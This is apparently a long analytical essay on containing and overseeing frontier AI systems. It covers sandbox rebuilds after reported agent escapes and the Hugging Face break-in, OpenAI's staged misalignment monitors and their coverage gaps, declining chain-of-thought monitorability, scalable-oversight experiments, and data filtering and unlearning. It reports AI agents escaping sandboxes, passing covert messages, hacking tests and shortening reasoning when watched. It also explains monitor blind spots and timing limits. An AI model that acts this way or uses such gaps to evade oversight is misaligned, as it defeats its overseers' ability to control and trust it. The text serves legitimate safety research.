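OpenAI had to rebuild the isolation of its training systems after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Until then, some of its sandboxes with no internet access could still reach a service that supplied software packages, according to OpenAI's account of the breach. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stronger sandboxes and fewer shared services. The company designed the new network controls so that breaking one component would not by itself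 open a route to the internet.

OpenAI also removed live internet access for its most advanced models during training. It replaced the web with what it calls an "offline world", a large indexed collection of saved web pages where models can practice searching and browsing without visiting live sites. They can still use browsers, coding tools and other applications, but can communicate only with authorized agents, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI says training and most testing don't require the live internet.

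On September 20, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration and escaped its offline environment. Business Standard reported that it reached a chatbot run by another company. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* and IANS's *Rogue AI threat* give the date as September 2, apparently a misprint, since OpenAI's own statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), gives September 20. The published accounts mention only one misconfiguration, even though OpenAI had announced a month earlier that no single compromise should be enough for a model to escape.

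OpenAI paused training and had teams of agents look for other ways out, using the models it considered best at hacking. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. They also found that agents in separate environments could pass messages through shared hardware, without a network connection.

After the July breach, OpenAI cut back the links between its training systems and the internet but deliberately kept some for performance measurements, logging and authentication. According to the company's post, the agents found weaknesses in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI fixed the flaws it had found, tightened the network rules and told the suppliers.

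OpenAI also stated that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. Almost every service could still have had weaknesses, and the isolation relied partly on monitoring, since some routes might have been usable without it. The search was also incomplete, as any such search must be, and two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems the day before the company described its rebuild on October 23.

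OpenAI resumed training on October 1 inside nested barriers. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* lists restricted containers (a light form of sandbox), virtual machines, network controls and monitoring. An agent that escapes its container should still be inside a virtual machine, and if it escapes that too, the network controls should still restrict it. OpenAI now requires these limits to withstand sustained, sophisticated attempts by an agent to break them. It has reserved substantial computing power for continuous attacks by its own agents, and it includes the results in the safety cases used to decide whether training may proceed.

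This arrangement is much stronger than an ordinary sandbox, but it is not an air gap. The offline world cuts the model off from the internet, while the systems around it kept outside connections for measurement and logins. OpenAI said it had repaired and restricted those services but did not claim to have removed every physical path, so a future misconfiguration or unknown flaw could reopen one. To get out of a truly air-gapped cluster, a model equally good at finding flaws would also need a person to carry something across, or equipment that someone had wrongly connected.

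OpenAI's policy is also temporary, as the company intends to restore broader internet access once its safeguards justify it. Engadget notes that OpenAI did not say what improvements this would require. Anthropic began restricting internet access for its newest models two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report.

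### Models that customers use

One objection is that a company cannot air-gap a model it sells, because customers reach it over the internet at any hour. RAND's 2024 report names this as a serious constraint on isolation. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart still listed as an open question whether companies could run models for users at all under SL5.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes SL5 facilities that strictly separate their internal systems, use data diodes, and rely on mathematical proof that the most important components behave as designed. RAND thinks companies could build them with existing technology. But the software would be fixed, connections would be limited and few people could enter, so RAND recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would be poorly suited to a public chatbot with hundreds of millions of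 users.

The better reply is that superdefense concerns the models a company has not yet released. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI begins to automate AI research, more of the best models' value will come from internal work and less from sales to customers. A company could keep its most capable system behind an air gap and sell a weaker one. Aschenbrenner's compromise of deploying only a superintelligence's inventions is similar.

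This reply works only while the isolated system and the commercial one stay separate. Once a company sells its best model, copies of the weights sit in every data center that serves it, and the strength of the original air gap no longer matters much. Competition would push companies to release early, since a model kept for research brings in no revenue of its own. The isolated model may also write code for the commercial one, so its work would reach the public even if its weights were never released.

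### The cost in research speed

OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Many of its projects were still waiting to move to safer systems at the time. A true air gap would cause more of both. An OpenAI security engineer, posting anonymously in September, complained that people kept telling him to just unplug the models. He replied that training uses many tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build, change and test the training environments.

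InfoCom recounts that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, made the objection more concrete in Fortune. If a data center has no internet connection, he said, the researchers more or less have to move into it, in Iowa or wherever it is. He questioned whether the gain in safety would justify that burden for a company that did it alone. Thiergart agrees that hardly any leading engineers would move to the desert, and thinks that the strict division of information usual in secret government programs would reduce AI companies' productivity too much.

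The SL5 draft would meet Adler's objection by extending the isolated network to a shielded office in a city such as San Francisco. Researchers could then live where they do now, although they would still work in windowless rooms without their phones. The office would depend on a long-distance encrypted link, and the task force has not settled whether such links can withstand attacks by a leading intelligence agency. The arrangement looks more promising for containing a model than for keeping out spies, because everything at the far end of the link is also inside the air gap.

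Aschenbrenner accepts that a company acting alone would fall behind. He argues that every American company should accept the same friction, because the country would be better off progressing at 90% of full speed with its secrets intact than at full speed with its rivals stealing everything. The 10% slowdown is illustrative, and nobody has published a measurement for a full air gap. If the true figure were 50%, companies would be much harder to persuade, especially if their competitors had not agreed to the rule.

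He also argues that delay will make the change more disruptive, because a government that becomes alarmed on the verge of superintelligence will impose extreme security on companies that have never practiced it. OpenAI's experience lends this some support. It had to stop work, find the weak points and rebuild while its most capable models were already in training, even though the security it was adding fell well short of an air gap.

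## Watching AI systems with other AI systems

Monitors have to review an enormous amount of ordinary work and catch a model that falsifies research inside the cluster or looks for a way out of it.

People could not do this monitoring by themselves. Someone who reads 300 tokens a minute gets through 18,000 an hour, so keeping up with the trillion tokens an hour of Aschenbrenner's imagined cluster would take roughly 56 million people reading day and night. Companies ran far smaller groups of agents in 2026, but people could not keep up with those either. TVN24's *Modele AI coraz trudniej monitorować*, a Polish report based on Axios, cites a researcher who analyzed the July attack on Hugging Face and said that agents perform too many operations for people to track as they happen without help from other AI systems.

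Whoever monitors an AI also has to understand its work. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) calls it impractical, if not impossible, for a person to review more than 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner takes some comfort in the idea that judging work is usually easier than doing it. He needs months to write a paper but only a couple of hours to tell whether somebody else's is any good. He adds that catching fraud might take longer, which matters here because a monitor's job is mostly to catch fraud. He also points out that GPT-2 or even GPT-3 could not reliably have detected a hostile GPT-4.

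### What the monitors read

Aschenbrenner wants monitors to read several kinds of evidence, because each can reveal something the others miss. Suppose a developer asks a model to make a training program run faster, and the model changes 400 lines. A monitor that reads the code might notice a backdoor. If the code looks innocent, the monitor might still see in the network logs that the program contacted a machine it had no reason to contact. It might find out why the model added that connection by reading the chain of thought. In the conversation, it might see the model insisting that nobody needs to review the change, or the developer asking the model to hide something.

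OpenAI has published more than one account of its monitoring. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks* (Ellis, 2026) reported that in March 2026 the company was using GPT-5.4 Thinking, at maximum reasoning effort, to monitor the coding agents its staff used. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor read the full conversation, including staff messages, the agent's chain of thought, its tool commands and their results. People saw only the conversations it flagged.

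A monitor that judges one step at a time can miss harm that appears only in the sequence. An agent might look up how a server keeps its logs, create an account and schedule a file transfer, each for a plausible reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not caught, which appeared during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring access.

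OpenAI had a four-stage monitoring system by October 29, 2026, when it published *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The early stages use little computing power on each piece of activity, and the later ones use more on suspicious cases. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* and NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explain how the stages work.

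The first stage consists of activation probes, small classifiers that check the numbers a model computes internally for worrying patterns. OpenAI set them to flag too much rather than too little. It is still studying whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehavior, so it also sends a random 5% of the activity they don't flag to the next stage. If the probes entirely missed a kind of misbehavior that occurred 100 times, this sample would almost certainly include at least one instance, but it would have only a 5% chance of including a one-time act.

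Next, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate tests. If it finds something suspicious, it hands the case to an investigating agent, which can read the agent's whole history, check what the task was for and run code in an isolated environment. OpenAI uses one investigating agent to look for security incidents that need a response and another to look for behavior its alignment researchers should study.

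For sensitive work, a final automated stage compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison could expose an agent whose account of its work differs from what its machine did.

According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, the company also tracks how often the monitors flag a model over the course of reinforcement learning, and uses the results to help decide whether to continue or change the training.

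### How quickly someone responds

A monitor can check each action before it runs or afterwards. Checking beforehand can prevent harm but slows all the work. OpenAI's internal monitoring checks afterwards, so training does not have to wait for every investigation. An AI reviewer checks agents when OpenAI trains its most advanced models and when its staff use its coding agent, Codex. These checks happen at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory. OpenAI is moving toward checks at least every 30 minutes. Where staff are on call, high-priority alerts usually reach them within 15 minutes, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

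When a model in training escaped its offline environment in September, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had not switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluations in which the attack on Hugging Face began. It later replayed the attacking agents' recorded behavior to its new monitors, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case because OpenAI ran it itself, knowing what had happened.

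Eighteen minutes is quick compared with the five hours or more that GPT-6.2 Astra needed to get through Zero Energy. But it is too slow to stop the theft of a trillion-parameter model over a 10-gigabit link, which could take only 13 minutes. Capping the link at 1 megabit per second would give the monitors 93 days to notice.

Someone also has to respond to the alerts. Diario TI reports that false alarms have kept OpenAI from paging people around the clock for everything it monitors. The company pages people at any hour only for the training of its most advanced models. It limits other pages to working hours, and it had turned paging off for internal Codex traffic. It is developing a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In a cluster of superhuman researchers, an automatic pause seems the safer default, although frequent false alarms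 would then stop a lot of useful research.

### Why monitoring might take half the cluster

Aschenbrenner suggests that monitors might need as much computing power as the models they watch, but he does not derive the figure. A monitor has to process at least everything the model writes. This can take fairly little computing power, because a language model reads many tokens at once but writes them one at a time, and the monitor may be a smaller model. If reading a token takes a tenth as much computing power as writing one, a monitor that reads everything once and gives a brief verdict would add about 10% to the computing power the work requires.

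However, the monitor often needs the earlier steps to judge the latest one. If it reread the history often enough to process every token ten times, it would use as much compute as the model. It could also use that much if it wrote a long analysis of each action or ran every program to see what it did.

OpenAI's probes spare the AI reviewer much of this reading. If they flagged 1% of activity, the reviewer would have to read only about 6% of the total, including the random sample. But OpenAI sends internal Codex traffic and activity from the training of its most advanced models straight to the reviewer, without using the probes. These are also the closest things OpenAI has to Aschenbrenner's cluster of automated researchers, so the probes may help least with the systems for which superdefense would most need a reduction in reading.

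Using a less capable monitor would also save computing power. In OpenAI's tests, however, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on its weaker siblings, Terra and Luna. Part of the difference came from OpenAI tuning the monitoring instructions for Sol, and Diario TI notes that the company gave no catch rates. Still, the result complicates Aschenbrenner's plan to use weaker monitors because they are easier to trust. The developer would have to weigh the weaker monitor's greater chance of missing something against the stronger monitor's greater chance of being misaligned. The monitor may also make the same mistakes as the model it watches.

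### The arithmetic of false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose models in a cluster take 10 million actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9 or 10 harmful actions and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

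If a person took ten minutes to check each alarm, one day's alarms would take almost 1,700 hours, or a full shift for more than 200 people. Nearly all would be false alarms, so the reviewers would probably start to dismiss them without looking closely.

A second, more careful monitor can reduce the number of alarms people have to check. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 95% of the real ones, about 100 false alarms and 9 real ones would remain, which would take people 18 hours to check. But because it would also dismiss some real alarms, the two monitors together would catch about 90% of harmful actions, compared with 95% for the first one alone. OpenAI makes the same trade-off in its later stages, using more computing power on a few cases so that its staff have less to check.

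OpenAI's early results had far fewer alarms than this example. The March system monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level, according to Ellis. If the monitor had wrongly flagged 0.1% of 20 million sessions, it would have raised 20,000 alarms. The low count could mean that the agents behaved well and the monitor was accurate, or that the monitor missed a lot.

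To tell the difference, a developer has to test the monitor on known misbehavior. A commenter on *How we monitor internal coding agents* objected that matching the problems staff had reported is a low bar for judging a monitor's catch rate. The objection is sound, because the monitor is meant to catch problems that staff don't notice. OpenAI now also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, which give a better estimate, but only for the kinds of misbehavior the tests include.

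### How much activity the monitors cover

A monitor can catch harmful actions only in the traffic it reads. If the 95% monitor reads only 90% of traffic, and harmful actions are spread evenly, it catches 85.5% of them and misses 14.5%, up from 5% at full coverage. The table shows the effect at other levels of coverage.

| Share of traffic monitored | Harmful actions missed by a monitor that catches 95% | Missed by a perfect monitor |
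|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | 0% |
| 94% | 10.7% | 6% |
| 90% | 14.5% | 10% |
| 75% | 28.8% | 25% |

Even a perfect monitor could miss a tenth of the harmful actions if it covered only 90% of traffic. Extending the existing monitor to all traffic would do more good than perfecting it.

The assumption that harmful actions are spread evenly may be too optimistic. If a model makes ten attempts at random places in the traffic, the 95% monitor will almost certainly catch at least one, even at 75% coverage. But if all ten happen in one unmonitored part of the company's systems, it will catch none. Developers therefore need to know which traffic is unmonitored as well as how much.

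Two researchers, one each from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring coverage at the company between July 21 and August 11, 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, and worked on devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and a broad summary, from which the company had the right to remove sensitive information, was published on October 22.

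According to CNA, the researchers estimated that OpenAI's monitoring covered between 75% and 94% of the activity of its internal agents built on GPT-5.5 or stronger models. They examined the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it during their visit. They also found weaknesses. OpenAI says it has patched all those affecting production except one, which it is still fixing, but the researchers have not verified this.

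In March, OpenAI had put the share of traffic outside its coverage at less than 0.1%, according to IT Brief UK. The two figures may not measure the same traffic, and the company's use of agents had probably changed by July. But a safety case based on the March figure would look much stronger than one based on the July figure, which is a good reason to have outsiders measure the share.

In its October account, OpenAI claims much wider coverage. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, it says it monitors every reinforcement-learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model can use tools. It says it also monitors all internal Codex traffic and most other work by models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. No outside group had published a check of this newer system at that time.

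### Reading the chain of thought

The chain of thought can reveal a model's intentions before its actions do. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* describes how OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a more advanced model during training. The monitored model sometimes cheated on programming tasks and often stated its intention openly, for instance by writing "Let's hack". The Decoder's *Suppressing AI's bad thoughts just teaches it to scheme in private* describes one case in which the model had to work around Pandas, a library for handling data. It made an empty imitation of the library and replaced 19 project files until all the tests passed. A monitor that saw only the passing tests could have mistaken this for success. OpenAI found that monitoring worked best when the monitor could read the model's full reasoning as well as its actions.

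Written reasoning also helps people investigate incidents. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led work on the Hugging Face investigation, said it would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026).

One condition for the method is that the task is hard enough that the model needs to write out its reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found that this was still true of the most complex tasks agents performed. On mathematics tests, models that could not write out their reasoning were about 1.5 to 2 years behind models that could. The participating companies also confirmed that their models' designs did not allow long reasoning outside the chain of thought.

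The reasoning must also be legible and include the considerations that determined what the model did. Aschenbrenner notes that models sometimes invent a justification for an answer they reached in another way. Training can make this worse by teaching a model to hide its reasoning, so OpenAI tries to avoid strong training pressure on chains of thought.

Researchers warned early that these conditions might not last. In mid-2025, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other researchers signed a position paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called the method a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Guan, Wang and colleagues added in *Monitoring Monitorability* that changes in training, data or model size might weaken it. They proposed tests to track monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can detect misbehavior from the evidence a model leaves. OpenAI promised to publish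 the results of such tests with its new models as long as the method remained important to its safety strategy.

### The decline in 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 with a warning that its chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's test results for three kinds of monitor: one that read only the chain of thought, one that read only the model's actions and outputs, and one that read everything. The monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on earlier models, while the one that read only actions and outputs did better.

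OpenAI also ran more than 13,000 tasks to test how well Astra could control the form of its reasoning when asked. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time when its reasoning ran to between 750 and 1,250 tokens. Sol's success rate was 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking managed only 1.7%. Following such an instruction is harmless in itself, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request could also shape it to mislead a monitor. In one evaluation, Astra wrote shorter chains of thought when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading them.

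The cause is disputed. OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater intelligence, which lets it do more without writing anything down. Astra also uses a small amount of recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI says this has had little effect. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the drop is too large to be explained by greater intelligence alone. It cites an AISI estimate that Astra, without any written reasoning, could solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 30 minutes, well above the earlier trend. AISI cautioned that the estimate may be too high, since Astra might have seen the problems in training.

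The cause matters for superdefense. If it is recurrent depth or some accident of training, developers could agree to avoid it. But if it is greater intelligence, early superintelligence will be harder to monitor however carefully developers train it.

Astra could solve an extra mathematics problem while working on something else, but a monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably could not do complex reasoning in secret when the task required a chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can use written reasoning without writing anything incriminating, much as someone plotting a revolution could keep a notebook of train times.

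Less informative reasoning also makes good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol, according to Financial Express. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have left less evidence for the monitors. The monitors' improved results on Astra's actions suggest that it behaved better, at least for misbehavior with visible effects. They are much less reassuring about research sabotage. An unauthorized network connection is suspicious regardless of the model's reasoning, but a falsified result may look exactly like a genuine one unless the reasoning reveals the falsification.

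In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that monitors that read both the model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. OpenAI had already warned in September that further declines in monitorability of this size would soon leave it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misalignment. Pachocki told reporters it was "very valid" to worry that models could learn to disable or completely evade monitors (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*).

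One alternative is to rely more on activation probes, which do not need the model to write anything. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models exploit flaws in their tasks to earn rewards, and describes probes that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so independent tests would be useful. Probes also have to learn from examples, so one trained on cheating in programming tests may miss a long-term plan to sabotage research, which may not produce the same signal.

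On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Goodfire, METR and Apollo Research. Apollo will have six people working within OpenAI for four months, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Among other things, Apollo will assess the claim that the monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert OpenAI's safeguards.

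### When the overseer is weaker

Even if a monitor could see everything a model did and read its reasoning, a weaker system would still be judging a stronger one. Research on "scalable oversight" studies how people or weaker AI systems can supervise more capable ones. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) found that people who consulted an unreliable AI assistant on difficult tasks did substantially better than either the assistant alone or people without it. This early result was encouraging, but the assistant was not trying to deceive anyone.

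In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models of different strengths play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat the oversight. They scored the results with Elo ratings, a chess system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A player with a 400-point advantage wins about 10 games in 11.

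Engels and colleagues gave each model one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, and compared both with the model's general ability, measured on a public ranking of chatbots. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once it played as well as the game allowed. They used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points above the overseer in general ability.

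| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a flaw hidden in a short program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The rates fell further against stronger systems. The Debate result is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge guessing at random would choose the correct side half the time.

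Backdoor Code is the closest of the four games to monitoring a coding agent, but more capable models won it more often mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, those from stronger models were no better at deceiving the overseer. The programs were short, and the flaws were often obvious to people. In Wargames, the models only described what they would do, and another language model decided whether the escape succeeded. The overseers in these games also lacked some of the evidence a company's monitors would have, such as network logs. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of how a real monitor would perform, but they suggest that a large gap in ability is dangerous.

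Developers could narrow the gap at each step with a chain of models, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Aschenbrenner similarly proposes using each generation of aligned models to help align its successor. Every step has to work, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the chances at each step.

For example, suppose an overseer beats an equally capable opponent 10 times in 11, and greater general ability improves both sides' play equally. Against a system 800 points more capable, the overseer would win about 9% of the time. A chain of four steps would reduce each gap to 200 points. Each overseer would then win 76% of the time, and all four would succeed 33% of the time. With ten steps, each overseer would win 86% of the time, but all ten would succeed only 23% of the time.

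Four steps work best in this example, but they still fail two times in three. Engels and colleagues compare such figures with other industries' safety standards, including a US limit for nuclear reactors of less than one case of core damage in 10,000 years of operation. Their method also implies that developers should choose forms of oversight that favor the overseer from the start, because adding steps to a weak method can make the result worse.

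Newer work has not removed the difficulty. METR's early findings suggest that agents able to complete longer tasks are better both at monitoring and at evading monitors, according to PulseAugur's *AI monitorability research shows reasoning traces boost detection of surreptitious behavior*. Stronger monitors therefore help, but developers have to keep improving them as the models improve. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes a way to supervise agents with formal guarantees, based partly on conformal methods, which generally use past cases to set a threshold that keeps errors below a chosen rate. The usual guarantee of these methods holds only while new cases resemble the old ones, and a newly superhuman model might well do things no earlier model had done.

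Aschenbrenner expects AI assistance to help supervisors a lot when a model's work is superhuman mainly in quantity, such as a million lines of code. He is less hopeful when the work depends on ideas the supervisors don't have, as if a model invented quantum physics while they knew only Newtonian physics. A monitor could still check whether the model had copied a file or contacted a forbidden machine, but it would have much more trouble judging whether a new theory of alignment contained a deliberate mistake.

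## Removing dangerous knowledge from the model

A monitor has to recognize a harmful action in time to stop it. Capability limits reduce the reliance on monitors, because a model with no knowledge of biological weapons cannot design one, whatever its goals. However, it is hard to tell whether the knowledge has really been removed.

Suppose someone asks a model how to make a virus more contagious and gets no useful answer. The model may never have learned the subject because its developer removed the relevant documents from the training data. It may have learned the subject and then gone through unlearning. Or it may know the answer but refuse to give it because its developer trained it to refuse such requests.

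Filtering and unlearning are capability limits in Aschenbrenner's sense, but refusal training is not. A model that refuses to help a terrorist still has the dangerous knowledge and could use it for its own purposes. Superdefense is for cases where alignment has failed, and refusal training has probably failed in those cases too.

All three models might give the same reply, so researchers tell them apart by trying to bring the knowledge back, usually through fine-tuning, a further and much shorter round of training. If a model recovers its knowledge of biology almost at once, the knowledge was probably there all along. Most of this research concerns people who download a model and retrain it to do harm, but the tests also matter for superdefense. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that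 it lacks a dangerous ability altogether. A safety case based on a capability limit would need evidence like that.

### Filtering the training data

To filter training data, a developer first decides which subject to remove. It then builds a classifier, a program that sorts documents into harmful and harmless. The developer removes the documents the classifier flags as harmful and trains a model on the rest. It tests the finished model on the removed subject and on subjects the model should still know. Finally, it tries to restore the missing knowledge and repeats the tests.

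O'Brien and colleagues followed this whole procedure with models of 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They filtered out biology that was related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. A language model drew up a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. About 8% of the training documents contained enough of these terms to be flagged, and the stricter version of the experiment removed them all. In the milder version, a second classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

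Measuring the models' ignorance was difficult. The standard test, WMDP-Bio, has four answers to each question, and always picking the longest would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer without seeing the question. They also used a version in which the model never sees the four answers side by side. The filtered models did about as well as guessing on that version, and filtering did not lower their scores in unrelated subjects.

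The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted relearning it more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. One of those safeguards, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous text. It quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same fine-tuning did not teach the filtered models the dangerous knowledge.

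O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a large number. Each attack took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run many more. They think good data would be harder to get than computing time, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000. That cost might stop a small group of criminals, but it would be a minor obstacle for a superintelligence that could collect and write the material itself.

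Anthropic's experiment gave a weaker result. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They reported a 33% reduction in harmful knowledge with no significant loss elsewhere. That percentage refers to the margin above guessing, which was small even before filtering. Guessing would have given 25% on the harmful questions. The unfiltered model scored 33.7% and the filtered one 30.8%, a drop of about three percentage points. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

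The most accurate classifier in the researchers' preliminary tests was a prompted version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on all the training data. They used it to double-check the documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged, but this filter slightly increased the model's harmful knowledge instead of reducing it. They suspect that the artificial documents in their preliminary tests differed too much from real ones. A developer who judged a filter only by its score on sample documents could choose the wrong one.

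Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. For example, they could remove a sentence on a skin disease from a news story about Syria and keep the rest. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge because they could not afford to train models large enough to have dangerous abilities. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to only about a 30-fold reduction in computing power. Both effects grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging, but the cluster Aschenbrenner imagines would run models hundreds of times larger.

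### Why unlearned knowledge comes back

Unlearning is attractive because a developer can apply it to a finished model. An early method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make the model worse at predicting dangerous text, but it can do too much damage to the model's other knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that gradient ascent reduced one model's score on WMDP-Bio to the level of guessing, but also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 82% to 28%.

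A gentler method from 2024, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains the model to shift its internal activity toward a random direction when it processes dangerous text and to process other text as before. RMU became a standard point of comparison, but researchers showed the same year that such methods were fragile. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites studies that recovered unlearned material by fine-tuning the model on that material or on unrelated tasks, by using prompts designed to get around safeguards, or by rephrasing the questions.

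Unlearning probably changes how the model uses its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place, so a little further training can undo the change. This is a serious weakness for superdefense even if nobody attacks the model, because a company would keep training its automated researchers and could accidentally restore their knowledge of biology.

Models that reason in writing can also leak knowledge through their chain of thought, where material they withhold from an answer may still appear. *REDaCT* (2026) proposes looking for the first sentence of the reasoning that contains material the model was meant to forget, then making the model generate the rest again. This is closer to an output filter than to removal, because the knowledge is still in the model. A developer using the method in a cluster would also need to save the original reasoning, or the method would erase evidence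 that the monitors need.

### Putting the knowledge in a part that comes off

Several newer methods store the dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the network so that the developer can delete it. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small part of each layer for the subject they wanted to remove. During training, text on that subject could change only the reserved part. They switched that part off when training on text known to be harmless, and they let text they were unsure about change either part. After training, they deleted the reserved part by setting it to zero.

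Labeling mistakes do less harm with this method than with a filter. When a filter misses a document, the whole model learns from it. With this method, a missed document tends to change mostly the reserved part, because that part already handles the subject.

Shilov and colleagues tested the idea by removing biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. After removal, the model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an unfiltered model, compared with 13 million after RMU. Their method made training about 6% less efficient. Ordinary filtering did about as well on this test. A model trained without the biology articles needed 85 million tokens, and one also trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental science needed 92 million. Their method's main advantage was that it removed the same amount of biology with less harm to the model's other knowledge.

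*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) extends the idea to several subjects, with a removable module for each. One training run can then produce the equivalent of many models filtered in different ways.

These methods have to be in place before training starts, but Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory developed one, called REX, for models that have already been trained. It is designed for "mixture of experts" models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the models they used, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight at a time. REX adds eight more, copied from the experts used most disproportionately for dangerous text. In further training, dangerous text changes only the new experts and ordinary text changes only the old ones. The developer then deletes the new experts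 and applies RMU lightly to clean up any dangerous knowledge that remains.

To see how well the removal lasted, the researchers continued training on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions without the life-science material. The table shows scores on WMDP-Bio, where guessing scores 25%.

| Model | Original score | After RMU | After RMU and further training | After REX | After REX and further training |
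|---|---|---|---|---|---|
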